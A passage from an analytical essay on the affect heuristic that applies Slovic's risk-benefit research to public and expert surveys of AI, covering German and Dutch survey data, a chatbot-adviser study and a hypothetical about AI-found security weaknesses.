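The card game gives people quick and repeated feedback, so their feelings come to reflect the real odds. Slovic and colleagues conclude that affect works well when experience lets people anticipate how they will like the consequences of a decision, and fails when the consequences turn out to be very different from what they anticipated. Smoking is their main example of failure. New smokers enjoy the novelty and think little about the risks, and they find it hard to imagine being addicted. In one survey, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start again if they had the choice.

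Other people can also manipulate feelings. One cigarette advertisement used the word "natural" thirteen times in half a page. Feelings also respond poorly to quantities. Slovic asked people to rate their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. Those who read that it would save 150 lives gave it an average of 10.4, while those who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives gave it 13.6. People can easily feel that saving 98% of something is very good, but they have little feeling for how good it is to save 150 lives.

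These failures matter for new technologies, whose harms may be slow, rare or unfamiliar. Few people have had the kind of feedback about nuclear power that the card players got from their decks.

### What weakens the link

Ganzach's result suggests that familiarity weakens the inverse relationship, although familiar and unfamiliar stocks may differ in other ways. Having plenty of time may also weaken it, but the time-pressure experiment gave only weak evidence of this. Finucane and colleagues noticed that for many items, including water fluoridation, their unhurried Australian students showed a weaker inverse relationship than Alhakami and Slovic's students in Oregon had. This may be because the Oregon students had worked quickly through a longer set of tasks, but they also lived in a different country, which might explain the difference instead.

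In the file-sharing survey, the link between perceived risk and benefit nearly disappeared among people who felt anonymous online, and it was weaker among music consumers who distrusted the industry and its regulators. Watson and colleagues suggest that distrustful people think about risk more carefully and that people who feel anonymous rely less on emotion. A simpler explanation for the anonymity result may be that people who think they cannot be caught see little risk, whatever the benefit. Both effects were small, adding about 1% or less to the explained variance in perceived risk.

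Weakening the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit would not necessarily improve people's judgment. The correlation would disappear if people answered at random, and it might grow stronger if they learned more about vaccines. A remedy should therefore make ratings more accurate, whether or not it weakens the correlation.

Slovic and colleagues offer their remedies mostly as suggestions. They recommend banning tobacco advertising because pleasant images probably make smoking seem less risky, and they want health campaigns to appeal to feelings as skilfully as cigarette advertisements do. They also suggest adding words such as "excellent" or "good" to medical statistics to help patients grasp what the numbers mean. These words would use feeling to give the facts more weight, but they do not report testing whether this makes people's judgments of risk and benefit more accurate.

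## Do people judge the risks and benefits of AI in this way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was among the first to apply the affect heuristic to the subject. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), he summarized the experiments by Finucane and colleagues and Ganzach's study of financial analysts. He inferred that because people usually know little about future technologies, they may judge a technology by an overall feeling, so that its expected benefits make its dangers seem less serious.

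He used himself as an example. He had once expected the most benefit from AI, less from nanotechnology, and the least from biotechnology. He worried more about engineered viruses than about nanotechnology, and not at all about AI. After studying the problems in detail, he ranked the benefits much as before but reversed the ranking of his worries, because the more powerful technologies now seemed to pose more difficult risks.

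One person's change of mind can't show that feeling caused the earlier opinion. Ganzach's finding about unfamiliar stocks supports the inference best, because AI was also unfamiliar in 2008. Yudkowsky overstated some of the other evidence. He wrote that time pressure greatly strengthened the inverse relationship and that news of low benefits raised perceived risk, but the experiments supported both claims only weakly.

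### Surveys of the German public and AI experts

The most detailed surveys of how people rate AI's risks and benefits come from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses", and each person rated a random 15 of them. For each scenario, people rated the risk to themselves, its usefulness, and whether its overall value was negative or positive. Each question had six answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100. The final version appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2025.

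Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, who also rated 15 scenarios each. The journal *AI & Society* published this comparison in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The table gives the main results from the 2025 preprint.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
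| Average perceived risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Correlation across scenarios | −.52 | −.53 |
| Correlation across people | −.64 | −.30 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | +0.70 | +0.62 |

On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that experts in the United States are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public is.

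The correlation across scenarios is almost the same for AI experts and the public, and both groups tend to rate the scenarios they see as riskier as less useful. The correlation across people is much weaker among the experts (95% confidence interval −.45 to −.12) than among the public (−.67 to −.60). An expert who sees more risk in AI than other experts do is only somewhat likely to see less benefit.

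Experts may rely less on an overall feeling because they know more, which would fit Ganzach's result for familiar stocks. But people who strongly dislike AI probably rarely make a career of studying it, so experts' views may vary less than the public's. That alone would weaken the correlation, much as the Oregon students' agreement about smoking weakened the correlation for smoking.

The last two rows of the table come from regressions across people that predict overall value from perceived risk and perceived benefit. Benefit had about twice the weight of risk for the public and about three times the weight for the experts. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give less weight to risk. In the same regression across scenarios instead of people, however, risk has nearly the same weight for both groups (−0.50 for the public and −0.48 for the experts). Experts as a group still value AI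 less in the scenarios they see as riskier, even though experts who see more risk than their colleagues don't value AI much less.

The overall-value question also allows a rough test of the shared-feeling account. If one feeling produces the link between risk and benefit, and the value rating captures that feeling, risk and benefit should be unrelated among people who rate AI's value the same. With value held constant, the published correlations across people imply a correlation between risk and benefit of about +.04 for the public and zero for the experts, as the account predicts.

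The fit is striking, but people may reach their value rating by weighing risk against benefit. If so, when two people give the same rating and one of them sees more risk, she probably also sees more benefit. Holding the rating constant therefore pushes the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit upwards, and could cancel a negative correlation that had nothing to do with feeling.

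### Why the surveys leave the cause open

Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust their ratings of risk and benefit to avoid holding mixed views. They did not test this explanation, and it would not account for why Skagerlund and colleagues found an equally strong correlation when separate groups rated risk and benefit. The 2024 paper also describes the inverse relationship as a cognitive bias, but the survey can't establish that because nobody knows the true risks and benefits of the 71 scenarios.

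Some scenarios name a harm or a benefit outright, such as "destroys humanity" and "improves our health". Another is "is misused by criminals", which it would be odd to call safe or useful. The public gave it the highest risk rating of all (+68) and a low benefit rating (−27). By a generous count, 25 of the 71 scenarios are worded this way. Without them, the public's correlation across scenarios weakens from −.52 to about −.41, so the wording explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

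The survey asked only one question about each quality. It also asked about harm to society, but the answers correlated so closely with those about personal risk (.93) that the researchers dropped the question. Harm to society and harm to oneself are different, and AI that "determines warfare" might cause much more of one than the other. Perhaps people answered both questions from a general impression, as we would expect from the halo effect. They may also have reasoned that whatever harms society harms them.

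The expert sample was small and not random. The researchers wrote to about 450 people, including their own contacts and authors of recent papers, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 whose answers they used, 62 described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts. Most lived in Germany.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares ratings of the same 71 scenarios by 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. Its averages for single scenarios are too unstable to show how the two countries differ. For example, the average value of AI knowing people's secrets was +16.7 in China and −100 in Germany. An average of −100 means that everyone who rated the scenario chose the most negative answer, which suggests that very few people rated it. In the survey of 1,100 Germans, the average for nearly the same statement was −45.7. The small German group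 also gave AI having its own consciousness an average value of +33.3, compared with −37.1 in the large survey. Even a reliable difference in how much people value AI wouldn't show that risk and benefit are more closely linked in one country than in the other.

None of these surveys changed how people felt about AI, so they can't show whether feelings shape the ratings. No published experiment seems to have repeated Finucane and colleagues' test using one-sided passages about AI. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group could read about AI that finds new medicines, another about AI that helps criminals commit fraud, and a third about something neutral. The researchers could also ask people how they felt about AI after reading, which neither of the earlier experiments did.

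### High hopes and high fears together

The German survey also shows that many people don't see AI as simply good or bad. The public's average ratings were above the midpoint for both risk and benefit in 29 of the 71 scenarios. For example, AI that drives cars scored +36 for risk and +22 for benefit. AI that creates valuable art scored below the midpoint on both, at −11 for risk and −38 for benefit.

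Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, found a similar mixture when they asked 1,388 Dutch adults about using AI chatbots for questions about their health. On a scale of 1 to 5, perceived benefits averaged 3.65 and perceived risks 3.54. The spread of the answers makes it unlikely that these averages come from a population divided between enthusiasts and opponents. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 81% of people were above the midpoint for benefits and about 81% for risks, so at least 62% were above it for both.

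Some of this may come from a habit of agreeing. The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed that certain things, such as answering an unlimited number of questions, were benefits and that others, such as leaking private information, were risks. Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both.

People can rate both the risks and the benefits of AI highly even if the two ratings are inversely related. Suppose one person rates a chatbot's risk at 3.2 and its benefit at 4.2, and another rates the risk at 4.2 and the benefit at 3.2. Both people give high ratings to risk and benefit, but the one who sees more risk sees less benefit. Polls that report widespread hope and worry are therefore evidence against the idea that people see AI as all good or all bad, but not against the weaker claim that liking AI raises a person's rating of its benefits and lowers their rating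 of its risks.

### Feelings that don't fit the pattern

A study of an AI financial adviser is harder to reconcile with the affect heuristic. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, most of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. They then separately rated their trust in the adviser's competence and in its warmth and goodwill, and rated how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

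People who felt more warmly towards the adviser saw slightly more risk (a correlation of +.08), although they should have seen less if people judge risk by a good or bad feeling. After Reani and colleagues controlled for trust in competence, how human the adviser seemed and some personal characteristics, each additional point of warmth-based trust was still associated with an increase of about 0.1 points in perceived risk on a 7-point scale (*p* = .048). Each additional point of trust in the adviser's competence was associated with a decrease of about 0.36 points in perceived risk.

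The positive link between warmth and perceived risk is fragile. It was no longer significant when the researchers also accounted for how much people said they knew about finance. People who reported more knowledge felt more warmth towards the adviser and also saw more risk, which may explain much of the link. The link was also not significant in the structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once.

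The study also did not test the inverse relationship, because people judged the risk of an investment, not of AI, and did not rate the investment's benefits. The researchers varied the adviser's picture, name and style of conversation, but none of these changed either kind of trust significantly. The results therefore don't show what would happen if people came to like the adviser more. They do suggest that liking an AI system and thinking its advice safe can be quite separate, especially when people have evidence of its competence.

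Self-driving cars are a clearer exception. In *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars on the Perception and Acceptance of Self-Driving Cars*, Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019) asked people how they felt when driving an ordinary car, reasoning that those with little experience of self-driving cars would draw on these feelings instead. People with more negative feelings about driving saw more risk in self-driving cars, but they also saw more benefit.

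This makes sense if the feeling is about driving rather than about self-driving cars. Someone who finds driving stressful may think any car is dangerous and still be glad to let a computer drive. The feeling seems to have pushed judgments of risk and benefit in the same direction. An overall feeling about self-driving cars might still push them in opposite directions, so the result doesn't refute the shared-feeling account. But it shows that knowing a feeling is unpleasant isn't enough to predict how it will affect both ratings.

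### When one ability brings both benefit and danger

Yudkowsky's later view that more powerful technologies have harder risks is a reason to expect AI's benefits and dangers to rise together. The same ability often produces both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery exposed no users and gave experts a chance to reject a weak design before it was used. An attacker who found a similar weakness in a system already in use could forge signatures.

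Suppose, for example, that an AI model finds weaknesses in 10 security systems a year, and that defenders repair 8 of them in time while attackers exploit the other 2. A better model finds weaknesses in 40. If the proportions stay the same, defenders repair 32 and attackers exploit 8. The benefit and the danger are both four times as large, so they are positively correlated across the two models.

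An enthusiast might accept that the better model will lead to 32 repairs but assume that attackers will still exploit only 2 weaknesses. An opponent might accept the 8 attacks but assume that there will still be only 8 repairs. Each has updated one estimate correctly but not the other, perhaps because of a general liking or dislike for AI. Adding up each person's estimates shows the mistake, because the enthusiast has accounted for only 34 of the 40 weaknesses and the opponent for only 16.

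But people can also disagree in this way without making any such mistake. One person may think defenders will get the better model first and repair 38 of the 40 weaknesses, leaving 2 for attackers. Another may think many organizations are slow to install repairs, so attackers will exploit 20. The first person sees more benefit and less danger than the second, so perceived benefit and danger are inversely related across people. Each person's numbers add up to 40, and evidence could settle their disagreement about how quickly defenders act.

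The German ratings suggest that people recognize, to some extent, that AI's capabilities can bring both risk and benefit. Six scenarios describe AI's general powers, such as "learns faster than humans" and "can optimize itself". On average, experts rated all six above the midpoint for both risk and benefit, and the public did so for five. The exception was AI that "can recreate itself", which the public rated as risky and not useful. Because these are averages, some people may still have seen only the risk or only the benefit.

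We can't tell from a person's conclusion about AI which kind of reasoning led to it. Two people who both expect 32 repairs and 8 attacks could disagree about releasing the model because they disagree about how much worse an attack is than a missed repair. We could test whether feeling has distorted an estimate by telling people that a model is more capable than they had thought and asking them for both numbers again. If an enthusiast raised only the number of repairs, or an opponent only the number of attacks, we could ask what they thought had happened to the remaining weaknesses.
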